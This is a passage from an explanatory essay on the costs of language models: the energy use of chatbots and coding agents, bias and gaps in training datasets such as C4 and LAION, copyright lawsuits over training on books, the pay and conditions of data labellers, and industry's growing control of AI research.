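The small numbers are for short answers, but people increasingly use AI for much longer tasks. Bahi's central estimate for a reasoning model's answer is 4.7 Wh, about 14 times the figure for a short answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. This estimate is much less certain than the one for chat, because nine of the ten estimates it is based on come from a single modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses an estimate near the top of Bahi's range, 33.8 Wh, for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and a lot of reasoning.

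Software agents use even more energy, because they call a model repeatedly until they finish a task. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of Google's median prompt.

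About 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote, and about 96% were earlier parts of the work that it had to read again at each step. Software saves intermediate results from the first reading, so reading the same text again takes less energy, but AI companies don't disclose how much less. Hausfather assumed it took 10% as much energy as reading new text, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. He estimated a range of 70 to 330 kWh by trying different assumptions and three published methods.

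In an earlier analysis, *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) used published estimates for an ordinary query to calculate the energy per token, then applied the results to his own Claude Code records. According to The Climate Brink, his median session used about 41 Wh, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh. Hausfather's figure is higher mainly because his sessions were longer, at around ten million tokens compared with Couch's 592,000.

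These are two people's records, and both men relied on estimates of energy per token that nobody outside the companies can verify. A newer tool, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, estimates a closed model's energy use from measurements of the open-weight models that perform most like it, run on known hardware. This is better than guessing the closed model's size, but it can't replace the companies' own measurements, so outsiders in 2026 are in much the same position as Strubell was in 2019.

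### From one question to the whole sector

The table starts with Bahi's figure for a short answer and scales it up. It uses the US average of 341 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, as Hausfather did, and assumes he works with agents at the same rate all year. The rows for a billion people show scale and are not forecasts.

| Use | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.12 g |
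| One person, 50 short answers a day for a year | 6.2 kWh | 2.1 kg |
| One person, a year of agents at Hausfather's rate | about 1,100 kWh | about 370 kg |
| A billion people, 50 short answers a day for a year | 6.2 TWh | 2.1 million tonnes |
| A billion people, a year of agents at Hausfather's rate | about 1,100 TWh | about 370 million tonnes |

Someone who only asks a chatbot questions can reasonably ignore the resulting emissions. A year of Hausfather's AI agent use consumes about a tenth of an average American household's annual electricity and produces about 2% of an average American's annual emissions. Those emissions are worth knowing about, but they are about half those of his round-trip flight from San Francisco to New York.

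The bottom row is more troubling. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. If a billion people worked as Hausfather does, with today's technology, their agents alone would use more than twice that.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's November outlook puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh. Data centres would then use about 3% of the world's electricity, up from the IEA's estimate of 1.5% in 2025.

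These totals include data centres' other work, such as storing photographs, streaming films and running banks' computer systems. Bahi cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that servers designed for AI will use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026, and some of those servers do other kinds of AI work, such as choosing advertisements. Attributing the whole 485 TWh to chatbots therefore overstates their electricity use severalfold. But AI is causing much of the growth. The IEA reports that electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in those focused on AI.

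Over the same period, the energy needed for a given AI task fell by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA. Both trends are possible because total use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy per token falls to a tenth and people process 15 times as many tokens, total use rises by 50%. Moving from chatbots to agents can increase token use far more than 15-fold. A simple exchange with a chatbot takes about a thousand tokens, while each prompt Hausfather gave his agent used an average of 2.9 million.

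Efficiency can also encourage use by making each task cheaper. When this effect is strong enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Hausfather points out that AI chips now do about 150 times as much calculation per unit of energy as in 2016, yet the industry's electricity use has kept growing. The gains still mattered, since he estimates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on 2020 hardware. Efficiency may not have caused the growth, because better models would have attracted more users anyway.

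Efficiency has kept up with demand before. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited a study which found that computing capacity in the world's data centres rose by 550% after 2010 while their energy use rose by only 6%. They took this as evidence that the "long-feared explosion of datacenter energy usage has not materialized". They were right about the previous decade, but that decade was a poor guide to the next few years.

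Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' emissions to grow more slowly than their electricity use, rising by 70% by 2030 while electricity use roughly doubles. In its earlier report, the agency projected emissions of about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the total from the world's electricity sector. Data centres' contribution to climate change is therefore modest, but it is growing while governments are trying to cut emissions. Hausfather thinks cleaner electricity would help far more than restraint by individual users, and estimates that running his agents on largely clean power would cut their emissions by about 90%.

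### Effects on the places that host data centres

Global percentages can make a large local effect look small. The IEA estimates that a big AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. A big AI data centre's demand can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second, which makes it harder for operators to keep the grid stable. Developers are adding batteries to smooth these swings.

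Whether residents pay more for electricity depends on the local grid. If the grid has little spare capacity, a large new customer may require new power stations and lines, and other customers may end up sharing the cost. If it has plenty, the new customer can lower average prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. The IEA sees a particular risk in the fact that developers can build a data centre faster than utilities can expand the grid.

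Defenders of the industry often answer complaints about water with comparisons. The programmer Willison (2026) calculates that the 10.9 billion gallons of water Google used in 2025 is about what 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley use. This comparison is a useful check on claims that AI is draining the world's water, but neither it nor a company-wide average per prompt shows whether a particular town has water to spare.

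Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that Google's new data centres in places with the greatest water shortages will normally use air cooling. But water cooling often saves electricity, so a data centre that uses less local water can need more power from the grid.

Air pollution is a growing concern because many developers are turning to on-site gas power rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas-fired generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. Sustainable AI Group's dashboard uses a default of 640 g of carbon dioxide per kWh for such generation, nearly twice the US average. At that rate, Hausfather's year of agent use would emit about 700 kg instead of 370 kg. Burning gas also releases nitrogen oxides, which can harm the lungs of people living nearby, and none of the companies' per-query figures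 include that harm.

"Stochastic Parrots" objected that the people harmed by climate change rarely benefit from large models. Patterson and colleagues replied that a large Google translation model had improved translation into English from all 100 languages they tested, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted about 4 tonnes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that only wealthy English speakers benefit from scale, and current chatbots handle many more languages than the models of 2021 did.

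It is a weaker answer to the complaint about fairness, because better translation doesn't compensate someone whose home has flooded, or a family living beside a gas turbine who may rarely use AI. The local part of the problem is easier to fix. The IEA notes that governments decide how to divide the costs of new power lines and power stations, and they can set special tariffs that make data centres pay for the upgrades they need.

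## Whose text and labour are language models built from?

Language models are trained on text, most of it written by people who never expected a company to use it this way. Developers also hire people to label and filter that text. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that a bigger sample of the web isn't necessarily a fairer sample of what people think.

### How a big dataset can leave people out

Bender and colleagues argued that some groups become less represented at every stage between writing text and its use as training data. Younger people and people in richer countries are more likely to be online. Some people outside these groups get online but are then pushed out. The paper cites research on Twitter users whose accounts were suspended after they received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.

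Next, developers choose which pages to collect. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links that people had posted on Reddit. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Blogs where older people discuss age discrimination tend to have fewer links to and from other sites, so software that follows links is less likely to find them.

Developers then filter what they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep web pages that resembled a reference collection, which included the pages found through Reddit. Google filtered a dataset called C4 with a list of about 400 "bad" words. Most were about sex, and the list included "twink", which gay men use about one another.

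Small losses at each of these four stages compound. If a group makes up 20% of a population, and its members' text is three-quarters as likely as everyone else's to get through each stage, their text ends up as about 7% of the dataset. Collecting ten times as many pages in the same way would not change that share.

This reasoning is sound, but the 2021 paper measured few of the losses. The Reddit figures describe the site's users, not the people who wrote the linked pages. The paper also claimed that white supremacist and misogynistic views were more common in training data than in the population. Its closest thing to evidence was a count of 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's data, which shows only that the data included such text.

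Later in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 and checked what its word list had filtered out. The list removed 42% of the pages that a program classified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it classified as White American English. The program was designed for tweets, so the figures are rough, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Documentation debt

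Nobody knew about that gap when Google released C4. Bender and colleagues had warned that once a dataset is too large to document, people harmed by a model have no recourse, because no one can trace the problem to its source. They pointed to archivists as a guide to how much documentation work developers should plan for. Archivists decide what to put into a collection instead of taking everything and removing items later.

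Dodge's team described a dataset of 365 million pages after it had been built, including where the pages came from and what the filter had removed. This showed that "too large to document" was too strong a claim, at least if a summary counts as documentation. But the team could do this only because Google had published its method, and a summary can miss something rare and serious.

### Two audits of LAION

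Some of the best-known audits concern LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes lists of links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers have used these lists to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion rather than chatbots, but LAION compiled them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplied much of GPT-3's text.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, reported that hateful captions became more common when LAION went from a dataset of 400 million pictures to one of 2 billion with English captions. The researchers used a program to score samples of the captions for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. For all three kinds, a larger share of captions scored above the threshold in the larger dataset, wherever the researchers set it. They later put the relative increase at nearly 12%.

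A comparison of two datasets is too little evidence for a "scaling law". Birhane and colleagues themselves suspected that LAION's software had drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web for the second dataset. If so, the cause was how LAION collected the data, not how much. Automatic scores can also be wrong. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned that one widely used program rated text as more toxic merely for mentioning marginalised groups. Still, the audit shows that developers can't assume a dataset will stay equally clean as it grows.

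The later version of the audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), traces developers' enthusiasm for larger datasets partly to a sketch in a 2017 Baidu paper, in which a model's error falls steadily as its data grows. Even if such a curve is accurate, it doesn't show what the extra data contains.

A worse problem came to light in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B, a later list of more than five billion pictures, included known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

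LAION, which had claimed to use "rigorous filters" against illegal content, took its datasets offline "to ensure they are safe before republishing them". It later put LAION-5B back online after removing thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) he had the impression that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures had built the original.

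About one link in 1.8 million was suspect, so a random check of 10,000 links would have had less than a 1% chance of finding even one. Thiel's team found them by searching specifically for abuse images, partly with software that matches pictures against databases of known examples. Good documentation therefore has to include searches for specific harms as well as overall percentages.

Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training data. That only partly fits LAION, which had no adequate record of what was in its dataset but did share the list, so Stanford could search it. Outsiders can't search the private datasets of the largest companies, and what happened to LAION gives those companies another reason to keep their data private.

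### Is training on copyrighted books legal?

An accurate record of a dataset wouldn't show that the writers had agreed to the use of their text. Consent has become the most expensive issue in disputes about training data.

American law allows some copying without permission, under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which favours the copier. AI companies argue that their models learn from books instead of reproducing them. Writers and publishers reply that the companies copied whole works without paying, to build products that compete with those works.

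Two judges in California ruled on this question within two days of each other in June 2025. Each sided with the company on training, but their reasons were very different.

In the first case, three authors sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The authors hadn't alleged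 that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the ruling doesn't cover that situation.

The second case was against Meta. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases because of market dilution. If a model trained on biographies can produce endless biographies, fewer people may buy the originals and fewer writers will bother to write new ones. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which can also lead to competing books. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a single person with a chatbot can produce countless books with very little effort.

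Meta still won, because the 13 authors who sued it offered no evidence of dilution. They argued instead that Meta's model could repeat snippets of their books and that they had lost licensing fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". The law professor Jorge Contreras lists the result in a table of rulings as "due to poor lawyering" (Contreras, 2026). Chhabria stressed that his ruling bound only those 13 authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

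Chhabria is right that a chatbot isn't much like a classroom. But the harm from market dilution may not depend on copying any particular book. A model trained only on old or licensed novels might flood the market for romances just as well. To show that copying caused the damage, an author would need evidence that the copied books made the model a better competitor. There is some such evidence, since Meta's employees described books as the best resources they could think of, and Alsup found that Anthropic valued books like the authors' for their good writing.

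### The settlement and the cases still open

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated library, where damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that this comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The number of books is far below seven million, partly because Anthropic had duplicates and partly because the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration.

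Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel saying that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". This overstates the ruling's authority, because other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and Chhabria criticised Alsup's two days later. The settlement also left open whether training is legal. It compensated people for piracy, and some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing.

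In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI company that had trained a competing search engine on thousands of headnotes from the legal research service Westlaw. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this wasn't fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ROSS system found passages in existing court opinions and generated no text, so the decision is only a partial guide to cases about chatbots.

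The biggest undecided case combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works, and OpenAI cites the US government among its supporters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Outsiders filed 56 briefs, of which 29 supported the writers and publishers, 19 supported the companies and 8 supported neither side. Stein had not ruled by late November.

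Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that at least 44 of those briefs raised market dilution. Unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make writers of genre fiction worry about being replaced on Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that the author of *Bridgerton* has no right to keep other people's romances off the market, even those written with AI.

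Licensing is the other main dispute. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that a healthy market in licences for AI training already exists. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both can be right, because a company can license books and newspapers far more easily than billions of web pages. Even books can be hard to license. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then learned that the necessary rights often belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Anthropic gave up sooner, after what Alsup described as "an email or two" to major publishers.

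Meta also faces claims that it shared pirated books with others while downloading them. It used BitTorrent, a system in which users typically upload pieces of a file as they download it. Meta argues that any uploading was part of the same fair use, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. The first trial over Meta's book piracy, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to begin on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

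These cases can't settle the complaint about consent. If training is fair use, companies don't need permission, which is what many writers object to. If it isn't, Chhabria expects that companies will usually have to pay rather than stop.

### The people who label the data

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine published the best-known reporting on data labour, describing work that OpenAI had sent to Kenya through the outsourcing company Sama. OpenAI wanted a program that could recognise violent, sexual and hateful text, to check ChatGPT's answers and help clean its training data. A few dozen workers read and labelled examples, some of which described child abuse, murder and torture in detail.

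OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under these contracts, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Workers told *Time* they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama replied that it expected them to get through 70, that they could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that counselling was available. It said the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and managers. OpenAI replied that someone has to classify harmful text to keep it out of training data, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

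OpenAI's first point is true, and it is awkward for critics too, because the careful filtering they want requires people to read terrible things. Its second point is weak, because OpenAI chose the contractor and the passages, and could have made better pay and care a condition of the contract.

In 2024 the Data Workers' Inquiry asked 15 people who do this kind of work, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, to investigate their own workplaces. They published essays, films, podcasts and comics. The research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google helped organise the project. In one report, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, described colleagues who turned to drugs to cope with what they saw. The project is valuable because nondisclosure agreements keep many of these workers quiet. But 15 accounts can't show how common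 such conditions are, and several concern social media moderation rather than language models.

AI companies now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far higher rates to write and grade difficult tasks. This doesn't help the people who read the worst material, but it means low pay in Kenya no longer represents data work as a whole.

### Can later training make up for bad data?

Bender and colleagues acknowledged that further training might correct some of what a model learns from the web, if someone chose the new data carefully. Such training is now standard, so the mix of opinions in the original text predicts a chatbot's behaviour much less well than it did in 2021.

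In 2022, OpenAI reported results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on examples and ratings from about 40 contractors. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues suggests why the two results could differ. They gave language models statements in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to judge the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to sentence them to death in imaginary trials. Models trained on human feedback said positive things when asked directly about Black people, yet showed the same prejudice about dialect. Newer models may do better, but the study shows that training can remove an offensive statement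 without removing the association behind it.

Developers can also start with better data. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens, with a detailed account of its sources and filters. Dolma is several times larger than any dataset in the "Stochastic Parrots" table of models, which is evidence against the idea that datasets must stay small to be documented. Most of Dolma came from the web, though, and its makers did not ask each writer for permission.

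The Common Pile, released in 2025, also deals with permission. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse, and used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each. These models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text. The Common Pile models did well on tests of knowledge and programming but worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

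This disproves the claim that nobody can build a capable language model without unlicensed text, but it doesn't show that a leading company could do without it. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models from the same year, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its eight-billion-parameter model performed much better. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of licensing from the effect of having far more data, and no one has published a test that does so at that scale. An open licence also isn't quite the same as consent, since people who chose one years ago may not have had AI in mind.

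### What companies disclose

Even judges have struggled to find out what the largest models were trained on. Judge Alsup complained that Anthropic resisted saying which copies it had used for training, and that it had handed over a spreadsheet listing the contents of its training data and then taken it back. Meta told a court in 2026 that it had used nine issues of the magazines in dispute over a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies have poor records or good records that they don't want to share.

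The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the questions and made some harder, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Training data was among the subjects on which companies published least. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business.

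The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Companies that have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data, and those with older models have until August 2027. The official template asks for the main public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of site names by the amount of content taken. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power in August 2026 to fine companies that don't comply. A newspaper can use such a summary to learn whether a company collected its site, but a novelist whose book was in a pirated library probably can't learn whether the book was used, because the template doesn't ask for individual works.

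## Who can afford to do AI research?

Besides private training data, which most universities lack, AI companies have more computing power and can pay higher salaries. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, date the gap in computing power to 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet competition. Until then, most AI researchers had used the same general-purpose computers, so they competed mainly on their ideas.

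Specialised hardware made competing expensive. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost $35 million. Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million. By another count they cite, large companies hired 180 academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, when some AI specialists could earn millions of dollars a year.

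In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies turn it into products. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* explains why AI is different. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and companies began using it in products almost immediately. The essay also cites a study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which found that company researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and computation and neglect AI's social effects and uses such as health care. This fits Thais's complaint that investment narrows research. But people who have thousands of processors will naturally study methods that need them, and the study doesn't show that anyone else had to stop working on other things.

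### How much of the field do companies control?

Ahmed and Wahed tried to measure which kinds of institution had gained from the deep learning boom and which had lost. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. Because the boom had little effect on the non-AI conferences, they used those to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without it.

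After 2012, large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference each year than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than estimated, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The richest universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by working with them.

This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated than the rest of computer science, but weaker evidence that computing power was the cause, because investors and students also rushed into AI after 2012. To test the computing power explanation, Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in papers from large firms and universities, and found that the firms wrote more about deep learning. Universities may have been unable to afford such work, but some may also have preferred other subjects.

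Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) covers people, models and test results as well as papers. The table gives their figures, including an update from the Brookings essay.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% in 2004 | nearly 70% in 2020 |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
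| Largest AI models that companies built | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Share of 20 benchmarks on which a company had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% in 2013 | 90% in 2022 |

They also found that companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as universities' in 2021. They used size as a rough measure of computing power, but it is a much worse measure of quality, as Hooker showed by comparing small and large models.

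Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the models. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand for advances in performance, historical importance or many citations, so the list doesn't include every model. A university can also do important work without building a notable model, as the Othello experiments showed.

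Companies are much less dominant in publishing. Universities wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11.5%, according to the AI Index. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out some that companies wrote with others, and the drop does not necessarily mean that companies contributed to fewer of the most-cited papers.

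Companies may also be publishing less of what they learn. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their most expensive models. A company that stops publishing its methods will lose citations, but it may keep its lead longer. The fall in highly cited company papers is therefore poor evidence that industry is losing control.

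### Does company money shape criticism?

Academics can check companies' claims without building the largest models, but many take money from those companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's.

In 1954, as the public learned that smoking was linked to lung cancer, tobacco companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but the projects were often chosen by lawyers, who refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The motives became public only when lawsuits revealed internal documents.

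Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies also began paying for ethics research and institutes when their reputations declined. To see how widespread industry funding was, they searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for any grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
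|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

When past jobs and funding during graduate study are also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a financial tie to one of these companies.

Because some cases are unknown, the true share of ethics researchers with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The reported share is also the same as for AI professors in general, so the table gives no sign that companies singled out potential critics. A small award 20 years ago counts as much as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite departments can't represent all universities, that the tobacco comparison is imperfect, and that they can't prove any company intended to influence academics.

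A more basic objection is that receiving money doesn't show that it changed anyone's conclusions. To test that, researchers would have to compare the work of funded academics with that of similar academics without such funding. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that studies in other fields have found that industry funding biases research. They add that Google accepts this principle when it suits the company, since it questioned a campaign group's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it. This evidence is a good reason to check funded research carefully, but it can't show how much bias there is in AI ethics.

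People with industry ties do publish criticism. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published their study of bias in commercial face-analysis products, including Microsoft's own. The conference that published "Stochastic Parrots" had taken money from Google in each of its first three years. Ahmed and Thompson have warned about industry's power even though their research project at MIT has grants from Microsoft and IBM.

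These examples show that company money does not always silence researchers. But nobody can count the studies that academics never proposed because they expected a funder to dislike them. Employers also have more direct control than funders, as Google showed when it tried to have "Stochastic Parrots" withdrawn.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, is more concerned about academics' dependence on companies than about grants. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that AI's successes in the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore need resources that a few companies own. In a social media thread, Whittaker says they can either pay full price, which none of them can afford for the largest projects, or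 get a discount by tying themselves to a company. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of her examples, including industry-sponsored doctoral programmes and a partnership on "fairness" between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation.

She compares the situation to the Cold War, when US military funding shaped what academics studied and some dissenters were punished. The comparison supports a worry about incentives more than a claim of total control, since the RAND Corporation, which depended heavily on military contracts, published Dreyfus's attack on AI in 1965.

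Whittaker's argument about dependence is stronger than the count of grants, because it doesn't require anyone to be biased. An honest academic still can't examine a model that a company keeps private, or repeat a training run that costs more than her department's budget. But Whittaker plays down the science too much. The transformer was a major advance, and people with plenty of computing power had not thought of it before.

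Gebru has tried to avoid this dependence. Her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and others. According to Brookings, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, roughly 400 times as much. DAIR's budget is enough to investigate working conditions or audit a product, but not to train a rival to the leading models.

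### Would better information solve the problem?

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), from the University of Michigan, reject the assumption, made in much criticism of hype, that people would make better decisions if they understood AI better. They define hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Thais and many other critics object to hype because it is inaccurate or unsupported, and the usual remedy is to teach people more about the technology and its social effects. Chowdhary and her colleagues instead ask what hype achieves, whether or not it is accurate.

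Chowdhary and her colleagues call the problem "AI entrenchment", in which power and resources become concentrated in the industry, AI spreads rapidly through one sector after another, and the public loses its say over the direction of the technology. A school district that thinks AI is inevitable may sign a contract for the software even if its staff know exactly how often it makes mistakes, so correcting a claim about accuracy wouldn't change the decision. They argue that the remedy is "not literacy, but contestation", by which they mean undermining the legitimacy of people who spread hype and organising enough collective power to pursue other paths. They offer tactics with examples from current movements, and accept that there is no simple solution.

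Their concern about power still holds if the industry's claims are true, because a company whose models can do most office work has more power than one that only says so. Of the three descriptions, only "transformative" is mainly about what AI can do, and the recent AI proofs support it, at least in mathematics. That doesn't mean a school or hospital must buy AI models, or must do so this year. "Inevitable" and "urgently necessary" are partly claims about what people should choose, so a better model can't prove them.

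The remedy depends much more on the facts. The sepsis tool that Epic sold to hospitals missed most cases, so a campaign against it would have helped patients. If another tool did detect sepsis early, a campaign to discredit its promoters could lead to deaths. Patients and staff need to know how accurate each tool is before they decide whether to oppose it. Under the Michigan definition, a true claim can also count as hype, so people who hear that a claim is hype still don't know whether to believe it.

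Campaigns need evidence for practical reasons too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examined cases in which people challenged the use of AI systems. Institutions often began by denying harm or obscuring who was responsible, so challengers had to document the harm and show who was responsible for it. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Impact Lingo* recommends demanding evidence for promised benefits and cites local resistance to data centres in Chile, Canada and several US states. These groups use both information and organisation, so "not literacy, but contestation" is a false choice.

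But *Push and Pushback* also shows why information isn't enough. When a dispute stays within technical questions that an institution has chosen, the institution's own justifications can shape the result. Even after a court ruling or a public promise, institutions often delayed changes or made only some of them, so campaigners had to keep up the pressure after they had won. Gebru has similarly said that even as a Google employee, she found it easier to influence the company's policy through outside pressure.

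### How much have open models widened access?

The best reply to these worries is that outsiders can now use very capable models without a company's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, modify it and examine its internal workings. One team was able to find the coordinates of cities in Llama-2's activations because Meta had released the model's parameters.

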